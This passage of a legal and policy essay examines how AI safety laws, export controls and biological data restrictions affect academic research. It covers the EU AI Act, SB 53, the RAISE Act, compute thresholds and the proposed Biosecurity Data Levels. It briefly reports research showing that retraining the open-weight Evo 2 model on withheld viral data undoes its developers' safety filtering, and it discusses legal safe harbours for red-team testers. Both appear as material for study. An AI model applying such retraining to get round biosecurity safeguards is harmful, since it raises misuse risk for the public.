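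Opponents of advanced AI are also trying to stop it under existing law. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, 2026). The Alliance had declined to endorse the Sanders–Casar ban in September, when its chief executive called for "a more measured approach".

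The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint lists five such practices, including recursive self-improvement and developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. Swenson reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems. The plaintiffs also say they have had to divert resources from other work, which matters because the law allows private suits only by those who have lost money or property.

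The plaintiffs want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. A letter from Public Citizen, reposted by Sommer (2026), describes the aim as pausing development of the most dangerous systems until enforceable safety standards are in place. Such an order would not directly bind universities, but academics who study the companies' newest models would also have to wait for them.

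Bot Mutiny reported that by 13 November no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response, so there was no free speech defence to assess yet. The companies could raise one even though the plaintiffs are private groups, because a judge's order is government action. In *Organization for a Better Austin v. Keefe* (1971), an estate agent in Illinois had obtained an order that stopped a community group from handing out leaflets criticising him. The Supreme Court treated the order as a prior restraint and overturned it.

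That precedent would be most useful against the request to block deployment. The companies could argue that the order would keep the public from a source of speech before anyone had shown that a particular model was unlawful. The plaintiffs would answer that a judge may close a dangerous business even if it also produces speech, as New York could close a bookshop where prostitution took place. If an order stopped only training, the companies would have a weaker speech argument and would probably rely more on other arguments, such as the lack of proven harm from models that do not exist yet.

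The complaint quotes the companies' own executives. Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, and Elon Musk spoke in 2023 of "civilization destruction". The First Amendment allows courts to treat such remarks as evidence of what a company knew. But if speaking candidly about danger helps opponents shut a company down, its lawyers will advise executives to say less, and the public will learn less from the people closest to the technology. The risk reports that California requires could produce more such evidence.

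### Sharing knowledge with foreigners

Export controls restrict who may receive knowledge. American controls can cover foreigners inside the United States, as the June order against Anthropic showed. If the government applied these controls strictly, a computer scientist would need to check the citizenship of everyone who attended her weekly meeting, which would make it hard to run a research group.

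The fundamental-research exclusion prevents most of that. The Commerce Department's rules exempt technology from export control if it arises from fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish it. The research must be in science, engineering or mathematics, and the researchers must not have accepted restrictions on publication for commercial or national-security reasons. The computer scientist may therefore discuss her method with her Chinese student months before the paper appears. She may also send a draft to a sponsor that only wants to remove its own confidential information. If the sponsor can veto the paper, she may lose the exclusion.

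The policy behind the rule dates from the Cold War, when President Reagan directed in 1985 that the results of federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should use classification when national security required control. An official who worried about a university project had to classify it or leave it open, and could not impose informal limits. This has served universities well, but it also gives a government that wants to keep more AI research from foreign rivals an incentive to classify more of it.

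Researchers can misjudge the limits of the exclusion. John Reece Roth, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on a restricted Air Force project to use plasma to control drones and gave two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, access to technical data. A jury convicted him in 2008 under the separate rules for arms exports. He received a four-year prison sentence, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the conviction. Roth's work did not qualify as open research because the contract restricted who could receive the data. AI researchers who work with a company's secret methods or unreleased weights could make a similar mistake, since the exclusion protects the results of open research but not necessarily the confidential inputs to it.

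The Commerce Department could narrow the exclusion without an act of Congress, because it is a regulation. A professor would then have to rely on the First Amendment. Daniel Bernstein's encryption case supports her right to publish to the general public, though the opinion in his favour no longer binds any court. Private technical help for a particular foreign recipient is harder to defend, because *Holder* allowed the government to ban even peaceful training given directly to designated terrorist groups. That case did not involve ordinary foreign students, so a court should demand a better reason for stopping an ordinary seminar.

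China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft exempts technology already made public through papers or open-source releases. A Chinese researcher could therefore discuss a published method with anyone. The American exclusion also covers unpublished results that the researcher intends to publish. This difference matters because scientists do much of their collaboration before publication, and a foreign colleague who may read only the finished paper can't help find mistakes before it is published.

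## Exemptions for universities and small developers

The main AI safety laws in Europe, California and New York mostly leave academics alone, as defenders of such laws often say, because the legal duties fall on companies that train or sell the largest models. But each exemption has limits, and an exempt researcher may still depend on a company the law covers.

### The European exclusions

Article 2 of the *EU AI Act* (2024) excludes research in two ways. The first exclusion covers models and systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The second covers all research, testing and development, including by companies, until the product goes on the market or into service.

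Suppose a hospital researcher builds a program that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The pre-market exclusion covers her while she trains it and tests it on old records. It stops covering her when she tries the program in a working emergency department, because under the Act the exclusion expressly does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Such trials are still allowed before a product goes on sale, but generally require a testing plan and the patients' informed consent, among other conditions. If the hospital later adopts the program for daily use, that counts as putting it into service, and the ordinary rules apply.

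The Act's first formal amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They postponed the duties for high-risk systems and widened access to real-world testing, but left the wording of the pre-market exclusion unchanged.

According to a recital to the Act, AI systems outside these two exclusions remain subject to it even when researchers use them (European Union). For example, the Act still covers emotion-recognition software that a psychologist buys for a study.

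For general-purpose models, the exclusion usually ends at public release. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a first upload to a public repository as placing a model on the market. A university might argue that posting weights alongside a paper is not commercial, and that the Act defines supply as something done "in the course of a commercial activity", even if free. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. A cautious university would assume that the exclusion ends when it uploads the weights.

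The Act's open-source exemption would then remove some of the paperwork. But many academics release models under research-only licences, which the Commission does not count as free and open-source. A scientist who forbids commercial use out of caution could therefore face more paperwork than one who allows any use. The Commission does let developers verify users' identities for safety reasons without losing the exemption.

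### California and New York

California's *SB 53* (2025) covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations, such as additions or multiplications). Its heaviest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. According to a State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version set that figure at $100 million, and legislators raised it to address opponents' objections.

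SB 53 has no broad exemption for universities, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) points out. The richest universities could also exceed the law's revenue threshold for large developers. Stanford takes in billions of dollars a year, so if "gross revenues" includes tuition, grants and hospital income, it would count as a large developer once it trained a model covered by the law. A start-up below the threshold would still have to publish a basic report and disclose safety incidents, but the law's penalty section mentions only large developers.

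New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two numbers. It also exempts accredited colleges and universities "in New York State" to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. The law covers models that operate in the state, wherever they were built, so Columbia could claim the exemption but the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could not. There is no obvious safety reason for that difference.

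The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), as the legislature originally passed it, had a broader exemption that covered accredited colleges regardless of location. It also made anyone who acquired full rights to a model take over the developer's duties. The amended law has no such rule and defines a developer as the person who trained the model, so a company that bought a model from an exempt university might argue that it had no duties under the law.

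The words "to the extent" mean that a New York university can lose its exemption for one activity and keep it for others. Selling access to a model would probably not be exempt. Publishing the weights is harder to classify, because scientists release models so that colleagues can check their work.

### Estimating training computation

Developers can estimate computation from two numbers. One is the number of parameters, which are the model's weights. The other is the number of training tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that the model learns from. The Commission gives this approximation for large language models of the standard design:

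training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. The model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The training program then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

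A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² operations. At the speed the Commission assumes for an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, a hundred of these chips could do this in about nine weeks. A well-equipped university could manage that. The same hundred chips would need more than 200 years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

In the EU, the example falls just below 10²³, the threshold above which the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it can produce language, or images or video from text. It is about 1/120 of 10²⁵, the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission had consulted on a general-purpose threshold of 10²², which the example would have exceeded. It raised the threshold because several of its sample models below 10²³ came from academic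 groups and research non-profits, and it did not think the Act should cover such models.

The margin is narrow, however, because the same model would exceed the threshold if trained on about 2.4 trillion tokens. One of the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters but exceeds the threshold because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Some academic models are far above it. In 2025 the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, with the national supercomputing centre, released Apertus, an open language model with 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 63 times the lower European threshold but about a sixteenth of the American one.

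Most academics adapt existing models instead of training new ones, and the European rule sets a high threshold for regulating this work. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes responsible for the new version only if the change uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Training the 7-billion-parameter example on another billion tokens would use one two-thousandth of the original computation.

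### A lower threshold for biology

The amount of computation used to train a specialised model is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A chatbot needs an enormous amount to become good at many subjects, including biology, but a model trained only on genetic sequences can become good at designing them with much less.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report on the training and testing of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, but lowered the threshold to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

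The choice matters for models such as Evo 2, which predicts and generates DNA. Its main developer, the non-profit Arc Institute, reports 40 billion parameters and about 9.3 trillion training tokens, each a single letter of DNA. The formula gives roughly 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. This estimate is approximate because Evo 2 does not have the standard design, but it would have to be more than 20 times too high for the true figure to fall below the 10²³ threshold. For a smaller version, with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives almost exactly 10²³.

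| Training operations | Model or legal threshold |
|---|---|
| 8.4 × 10²² | The 7-billion-parameter example |
| 10²³ | EU indicator of a general-purpose model; 2023 US threshold for biological models |
| 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Evo 2 |
| 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Apertus |
| 10²⁵ | EU presumption of systemic risk |
| 10²⁶ | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |

Lowering the computing threshold in the state laws would not be enough to cover Evo 2, because both laws apply only to models trained on broad data and designed for general use. A DNA model probably meets neither condition. The European rules on general-purpose models probably do not cover it either, since the Commission excludes specialised models for tasks such as weather forecasting, even those trained with 10²⁴ operations. A biologist who wants to post a specialised protein model is therefore probably outside all three sets of rules, however much computing she uses.

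*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the published evidence and found that it did not show an immediate risk from the language models or biological tools of the time. The general-purpose models it discussed, such as GPT-4, are now far behind the best. The paper also recommended that regulators concentrate on models built for biology rather than on all general-purpose models. This supports a separate rule for biology, though not necessarily one set at 10²³, which would apply equally to a model of crop genes and a model of viruses.

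### Dependence, partnerships and unclear wording

An exemption can spare a university the cost of compliance, but it doesn't require companies to release their models. Academics who study the most capable systems rely on others to build them, and if a rule leads a developer to keep its weights private, exempt researchers lose access along with everyone else. The government's June 2026 action against Anthropic had the same effect, since professors using Fable 5 lost access whether or not any safety law covered them.

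Some universities belong to a group that opposed the RAISE Act, even though the bill exempted universities. The AI Alliance, whose members include technology companies, New York University, Cornell and Carnegie Mellon, called the bill "unworkable" in a June 2025 letter, according to The Verge's *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*. The letter is weak evidence that academics opposed the bill because they depend on companies' models, since a university's membership does not show that its researchers agreed with the letter, and the group's later advertisements warned about jobs.

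Joint projects are a more direct problem. In New York, a company that trains a frontier model with a university cannot use the university's exemption. In Europe, a project that also aims to develop a product might not count as having science as its "sole purpose", although the pre-market exclusion would still cover it until release. When a consortium releases a general-purpose model, the Commission usually holds the coordinator responsible, which could be a university. Universities can also take on obligations through contracts. UIDP, an organisation for universities and companies that do research together, expects a proposed federal law for large developers to affect them through research agreements and purchasing.

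*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* argues that it is increasingly difficult to separate laboratory from real-world testing, and scientific from commercial aims. A hospital researcher might believe her trial is purely scientific while her university's technology office hopes to license the program. A company can pay a lawyer to resolve this ambiguity, but a doctoral student may drop the trial without the issue ever reaching a court.

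The American definitions can also mislead a careful reader. A student who slightly retrains a very large open-weight model probably does not become a frontier developer under either state law, because the developer must personally have used, or intend to use, the amount of computation that defines a frontier model. She might think otherwise because both laws count the original training run as well as later changes toward a model's computation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that companies that only use, host or build applications on other people's models fall outside New York's law. One sentence extending this to academic fine-tuning would remove the doubt.

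### Public computing and protection for testers

Governments can reduce academics' dependence on companies by paying for computers. New York's law exempts Empire AI, a computing consortium for the state's research institutions. SB 53 would create a body to plan CalCompute, a public cluster that the University of California might host, but that part of the law takes effect only if legislators fund it. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) contains the CREATE AI Act, which would establish a shared national pool of computing and data for researchers. These programmes could support many projects the size of the 7-billion-parameter example. They are unlikely to match the largest companies' computing power, so researchers will still need access to private models.

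Independent safety testers also need legal protection. A researcher looking for dangerous behaviour often has to send prompts that a company's terms of service forbid, and the company may close her account or threaten to sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise that good-faith testers who follow rules for reporting flaws would not face legal action or account suspension. Hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter supporting the idea.

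Existing law gives testers some protection. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics who wanted to create fake profiles on job websites to check for discrimination feared prosecution under the federal hacking statute and challenged it on First Amendment grounds. The judge avoided the constitutional question by holding that breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime under that statute. The ruling does not stop a company from suing for breach of contract or closing an account. In 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused to exempt AI safety testers from the copyright law at issue in the DVD case, partly because the obstacles they described came mostly from companies' control of their own services.

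SB 53 and the RAISE Act do only a little to help outside researchers test models. Under both laws, giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so a company can invite testers before publishing its report. But neither law protects a professor who tests a model without an invitation. A statutory safe harbour could protect her on the condition that she report serious flaws privately before publishing them and avoid harming other users. This would add to public knowledge of dangerous models without restricting anyone's research, so it is one of the few safety measures that academic freedom advocates should favour.

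### Dangerous models from universities

A blanket exemption for universities would be a mistake, because a published model can do the same damage whoever trained it. Evo 2's developers chose to leave some viral data out of its training, but another laboratory might not. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and access to materials needed to make a dangerous pathogen. Many of them presumably work at universities. American law already requires universities to register before keeping anthrax and other dangerous agents, with no general exception for academic work.

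The size exemptions have the same weakness. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Starting in 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, after considering academics' views.

Legislators could exempt activities instead of institutions. A university would remain free to train and study models and publish papers about them, but would need a safety check before releasing the weights of a biological model with specified dangerous abilities. If the government paid for the check and had to finish it within a few weeks, a small laboratory could comply without a lawyer. A biologist with a harmless enzyme model would lose little time, but one whose model designs viruses could be barred from publishing its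 weights and would then have a real First Amendment claim.

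## Restrictions on biological data and publications

A government worried about biological AI models can restrict the data they would learn from, or the scientific papers that report those data, before anyone trains a model.

Biologists are used to sharing their data and publications. A scientist who finds an unfamiliar gene can compare it within seconds with the sequences in GenBank, a free archive that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) maintains. Journals usually require researchers to deposit new sequences and protein structures in a public database so that others can check and reuse them. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on structures that laboratories around the world had been adding to the Protein Data Bank since 1971.

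Most official advice is to make more data available. According to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), which summarises a report by the US National Academies, good data sets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource* recommends a single entry point for researchers to access high-quality data. In *The Invisible Infrastructure*, Proffitt (2026) reports a panel's warning that the public databases that biomedical research relies on are fragile and underfunded. The case for restriction concerns a small part of the data, mostly about viruses.

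### What Evo 2's developers left out

The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals, plants and fungi. They wanted to "preempt the use of Evo for the development of bioweapons", according to *Experts warn open access bio-data could help AI design dangerous pathogens* (Iraola Iribarren, 2026). The makers of ESM3, a protein model, also held back certain viral sequences, and both decisions were voluntary.

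The omissions affected the models' performance. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that ESM3 did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses, and that Evo 2 did poorly at predicting how well variants of human viruses would function. This is evidence that a model's abilities depend on the kind of data it was trained on.

But Evo 2 is an open-weight model, so anyone with suitable data can train it further. Some of the same researchers tested this in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*. After further training on the kind of data its developers had withheld, the model made better predictions about human viruses. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) also found weaknesses in relying on data filtering alone. Neither result shows that the retrained model could design a working pathogen,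 which is much harder than doing better on a prediction test.

Excluding data also hinders legitimate research. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) points out that developers would have to exclude large amounts of data, while the most competitive AI systems start from models trained on as much as possible. Evo 2 is therefore a weaker tool for vaccine researchers, and probably also for plant scientists studying a cassava virus, even though nobody expects such a virus to cause a human pandemic. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Axios, in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, that developers are making their "best guess" because they have no expert guidance on which data pose a meaningful risk.

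### The Biosecurity Data Levels

Pannu and her co-authors offered a first version of that guidance in February 2026. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) presented the proposal in *Science*, and the longer paper by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues supplies most of the detail. *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026) traces the idea to the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists had agreed on precautions for the new field of genetic engineering. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data after the anniversary meeting. Some news reports said they endorsed the five levels themselves, but the two papers do not claim this.

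The levels run from BDL-0 to BDL-4. Their name imitates the biosafety levels that laboratories use, but the two systems are otherwise unrelated.

| Level | Data covered | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All other biological data, which is the vast majority | None required |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, activity logs, limits on bulk downloads |
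| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics, such as the range of species they infect | Identity checks, hardware security keys, watermarks in the data |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses from families likely to infect humans, such as transmissibility or resistance to treatment | Approval of the particular use, analysis inside a secure system |
| BDL-4 | Traits of variants more dangerous than known natural strains, from families likely to cause human pandemics | Advance screening and the closest monitoring, including facial recognition |

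The higher levels mainly cover functional data, meaning measurements of what a virus or one of its parts does. It is hard to tell from a virus's genome alone how it will behave in a body. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* identifies the shortage of functional data as a current barrier to more capable models. If that is right, controlling such data could slow the most worrying developments while leaving nearly everything else open.

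Bloomfield and colleagues present the levels as hypotheses that need testing, and they mention evidence against their own assumption. Some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will function. If future models can work out the rest from sequences, controls on functional data will achieve much less, and officials will want stricter rules for BDL-1. As written, that level is already broad enough to cover a new sequence of a tomato virus.

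Data that are already public would stay open, because copies exist all over the world and withdrawing them would mostly inconvenience people who obey the rules. This limits what the framework could do at first, since someone could still retrain an open model on existing data. Its supporters expect it to help more as new data are produced. Experiments that produce functional data are expensive and require expertise, whereas computing power and code are easy to get, so supporters think a government has more control over the next data set than over the next model. They also think the framework could encourage openness, since developers could publish weights with less worry if the data needed to misuse them were hard to get.

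Bloomfield and colleagues propose that Congress set up a Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics to write the classification rules. They do not want NIH to be the long-term regulator, because it funds much of the research, but they would accept a first version from NIH if Congress doesn't act.

### From collection to access

Suppose a virologist at the biologist's university wants to measure how changes in a common respiratory virus affect the antibodies people develop against it. She hopes to design a longer-lasting vaccine.

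Before collecting any data, she would classify the project, ideally with a simple tool from the Board. Immune evasion in a human virus would probably put it in BDL-3. A university or regional committee would check her classification within a guaranteed time, though the proposal doesn't specify how long. The Board would review the most worrying kinds of experiment. If she thought the level was too high, she could appeal to an independent body.

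The finished data would go into a trusted research environment, a secure computing system where approved users can analyse data but not download them. Since the proposal regulates data sets, not papers, the researcher could presumably still publish her findings, but without the full data that journals normally expect.

A year later, a researcher at a small college asks to train a vaccine-design model on her measurements. He proves his identity and agrees to use the data only for a project in the public interest, which officials then approve. He submits his code and trains the model inside the system, while software monitors for unusual behaviour. A reviewer checks every result for dangerous content before it leaves. He can export his accuracy figures and graphs, but if he used the most hazardous data, he would have to leave the raw weights behind. In that case, his own model would not benefit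 from the trade of tighter controls on data for fewer restrictions on model weights.

### Objections and the patient-data comparison

A scientist who doubted results based on restricted data would also need approval to use that data, which is a real obstacle to reproducing the results. Bloomfield and colleagues can point to health research, where scientists already work with patient records under similar restrictions. Some secure systems publicly log every analysis run on the real data, which is more than many ordinary papers offer. An approved colleague could rerun the same code on the same data, but someone without an institutional affiliation could not.

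Outsiders sometimes find things that insiders miss. In 2021 the virologist Jesse Bloom found cloud-storage copies of early coronavirus sequences from Wuhan that NIH had removed from its archive at the request of the Chinese researchers who had submitted them. Recovering them would have been much harder under a system that let nobody keep copies. A government might also prefer to leave questions about a pandemic's origin alone.

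Critics can also point to NIH's record with human genetic data. Its committees can take months to answer a request for access, and Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge complaints that some refusals seem arbitrary, obscure or aimed at disfavoured research. Scientists also find the refusals hard to appeal. The proposed remedies are deadlines and an independent appeal. These are good remedies, but the proposal would be stronger if requests were approved automatically when officials missed the deadline, at least for BDL-1 and BDL-2.

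The comparison with patients is also limited because a patient has a personal interest in privacy and may have agreed to share a genome only on certain terms. Restrictions on viral data protect no one's privacy, so they have to rest entirely on a prediction about public danger, which officials can stretch more easily than the terms of a consent form.

A new outbreak would be the hardest test of speed. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by an academic at the University of Virginia, notes that scientists openly shared the first coronavirus genome on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories were studying how the virus attached to human cells, and vaccine makers were using the results. Much of that work could have fallen in BDL-3 or BDL-4. The proposal would lift restrictions during a significant outbreak, but in January 2020 nobody knew how significant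 this one would be, and an expert panel might not yet have met. The academic supports the framework but wants the exception to work without committee deliberation. One way would be to keep data on any newly discovered human virus open until the Board decided otherwise.

Requiring users to register does not necessarily slow data sharing. During the pandemic, most laboratories shared coronavirus genomes through GISAID, a database that requires users to identify themselves and accept its terms. Scientists received millions of sequences through it. But some researchers complained that GISAID had cut off their access without a clear explanation, and they had no independent body to appeal to.

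Critics can fairly call the current draft vague. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise older rules for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", but use the same phrase to define their own levels. They answer that the Board would replace the phrase with lists of virus families, data types and quantities. Until then, two careful committees could assign the same experiment to different levels.

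Small laboratories would find the secure systems expensive, so the proposal calls for Congress to fund the construction of a shared one and suggests that user fees could cover its running costs. Those fees could be a burden for a small college. Researchers in poorer countries, including those who collected the original samples, might have even more trouble. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu viruses with the World Health Organization because it feared that companies would use them to make vaccines it could not afford. A country that had to apply abroad to study data from its own outbreak would have a similar grievance.

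Openness also helps academic careers. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an earlier post on the same blog, warns that promotion committees only recently began to value open software and would give little credit for a tool released under controlled access. They would probably treat controlled-access data the same way.

Lu and Lewis (2025), in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, think policy built around misuse is too reactive, and want governments to promote the benefits of biological AI as actively as they reduce its risks. Pannu replies to sceptics that people have repeatedly failed to predict what AI will do, so it is worth guarding against the worst outcomes before anyone knows when they might arrive. Her argument justifies a narrow rule for the most hazardous new data. It supports BDL-1 less well, because uncertainty alone could justify almost any restriction.

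### The bird flu papers

Long before biological AI, scientists argued over whether to publish two papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus kills many of the people it infects but rarely spreads from person to person. In 2011, two NIH-funded groups, Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reported versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use as stand-ins for humans. Both groups wanted to know whether H5N1 could cause a human pandemic and what warning signs to look for.

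Fouchier had sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, asked both journals to print the conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the work. The request had no legal force. The journals delayed publication while officials looked for a way to give the details to scientists who needed them, such as those monitoring infected poultry.

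No workable way emerged to share the restricted findings privately. The American export exclusion for open research might not cover them, so even a private exchange between laboratories in two countries could require a licence. In February 2012 experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing in full after a delay. The advisory board reviewed revised versions in March and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

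Defenders of openness often cite this reversal, but a third of the board still wanted to withhold part of Fouchier's paper, and the majority knew that the alternative to publication was a system that did not yet exist. The Biosecurity Data Levels would create such a system in advance. Yandell notes in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that researchers also voluntarily stopped their H5N1 experiments until January 2013, and that new federal rules followed in February.

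The Dutch government went further than the American one by telling Fouchier that he needed an export licence under EU rules on dual-use goods to send his manuscript abroad. He objected that this was censorship, applied under protest, and received the licence in April 2012. His employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the requirement in court. The EU rules exempt basic scientific research, but in 2013 a Dutch court held that the exemption did not cover this work because it had a practical aim. An appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether Fouchier had needed a licence. The lower court's reasoning was worrying for scientists because most research on disease has a practical aim.

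### Conditions on federal money

American rules on dual-use research, legitimate research that others could misuse, have worked mainly through funding. The Obama administration paused funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS in 2014. According to Reason (2025), the first Trump administration resumed it in 2017 with special review of the riskiest projects, and the Biden administration issued a new framework in 2024. UNMC's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* reports that the 2024 rules covered more experiments than before but fewer than an earlier proposal that had alarmed scientists.

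The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced all of these on 20 July 2026 and is now in force. It bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, defined as research that enhances a biological agent in any of seven broad ways, such as making it more transmissible, and could have serious consequences for society. It also bars federal funding for life sciences research in countries of concern. If a project might count as dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist and her university must analyse its risks and benefits, and a new independent board must review it, normally within 90 days. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current grants and up to five years of future ones. Recipients must also agree that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them, which makes it easier to sue them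 under the fraud laws for a false certification.

The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational work, even the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will have a group of agencies monitor AI in biology instead of cutting off funding for it. The biologist may therefore train her protein model, but she would have to check any plan to build one of its designs in the laboratory against the seven categories. No American rule yet sorts data into levels, and a September review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), still described the five levels as a proposal.

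NIH's director welcomed the explicit ban in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), arguing that the forbidden work can significantly endanger American lives. Some scientists who share his concern dislike how the ban is drafted. In a *Science* report excerpted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, said the possible ways of applying it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". In the same report, Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, said she thought the government meant to "put a chill" on infectious disease research generally. The microbiologists' society ASM (2026) supports strong oversight but expects the ban's broad categories to weaken the country's response to future outbreaks.

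Some evidence supports their fear. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the controversy, officials paused 40 projects in 2025 under the executive order that preceded the policy. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said flagged projects would stay paused until agencies had issued guidance and created the review board. The policy gives 120 days for guidance in one passage and 180 in another, so some researchers could wait until January 2027.

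Regulating research through funding conditions is legally easier because nobody has a right to a grant, so a scientist who loses money for an experiment has a weak First Amendment claim. Conditions that limit what she may publish are harder to defend. In 1991 NIH offered Stanford University a contract to study an artificial heart device, with a clause that let officials block the release of preliminary findings. Stanford refused the clause and lost the contract. A federal trial judge held in *Stanford University v. Sullivan* that the clause violated the First Amendment, partly because its standards were vague. Other courts need not follow the decision, but it is the closest precedent.

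Parts of the 2026 policy come near that line. It counts an "information hazard" among the harms that can make research dangerous, so an experiment could lose funding partly because of what readers might learn from it. A scientist's plan for reducing risk may have to include telling a journal about the work before submitting it. Universities that take federal money must also avoid releasing information that compromises national security, and this requirement is not clearly limited to federally funded projects. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could not require groups fighting HIV to adopt a policy against prostitution to receive a grant, because the condition reached beyond the funded programme. A university ordered to withhold a paper on privately funded research would have a similar argument.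 For journals, the policy only suggests extra review.

Rules that apply only as a condition of grants don't cover people who don't take them. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* identifies the same gap in the rules for checking orders of synthetic DNA and urges Congress to close it. For this reason, Bloomfield and colleagues want their data rules to bind all scientists. This makes sense for safety, since a private laboratory's data could be just as useful to an attacker, but it would give up the legal advantage of funding conditions.

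A court would then have to decide whether data are speech. The Supreme Court's remark in *Sorrell* that creating and sharing information is speech would help a challenger, who would also argue that the levels sort information by subject. The guaranteed deadlines and appeals would help the government, because they resemble the safeguards the Court requires when officials license speech. *Lamont*, the case about communist mail, might be the government's biggest problem at the lower levels, because a plant scientist could object to having to identify herself to read the genome of a tomato virus. The government would have a much stronger case for BDL-4, because few people have a legitimate use for the data, which concern variants more dangerous than anything known in nature.

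## Safety filters and vetted access for scientists

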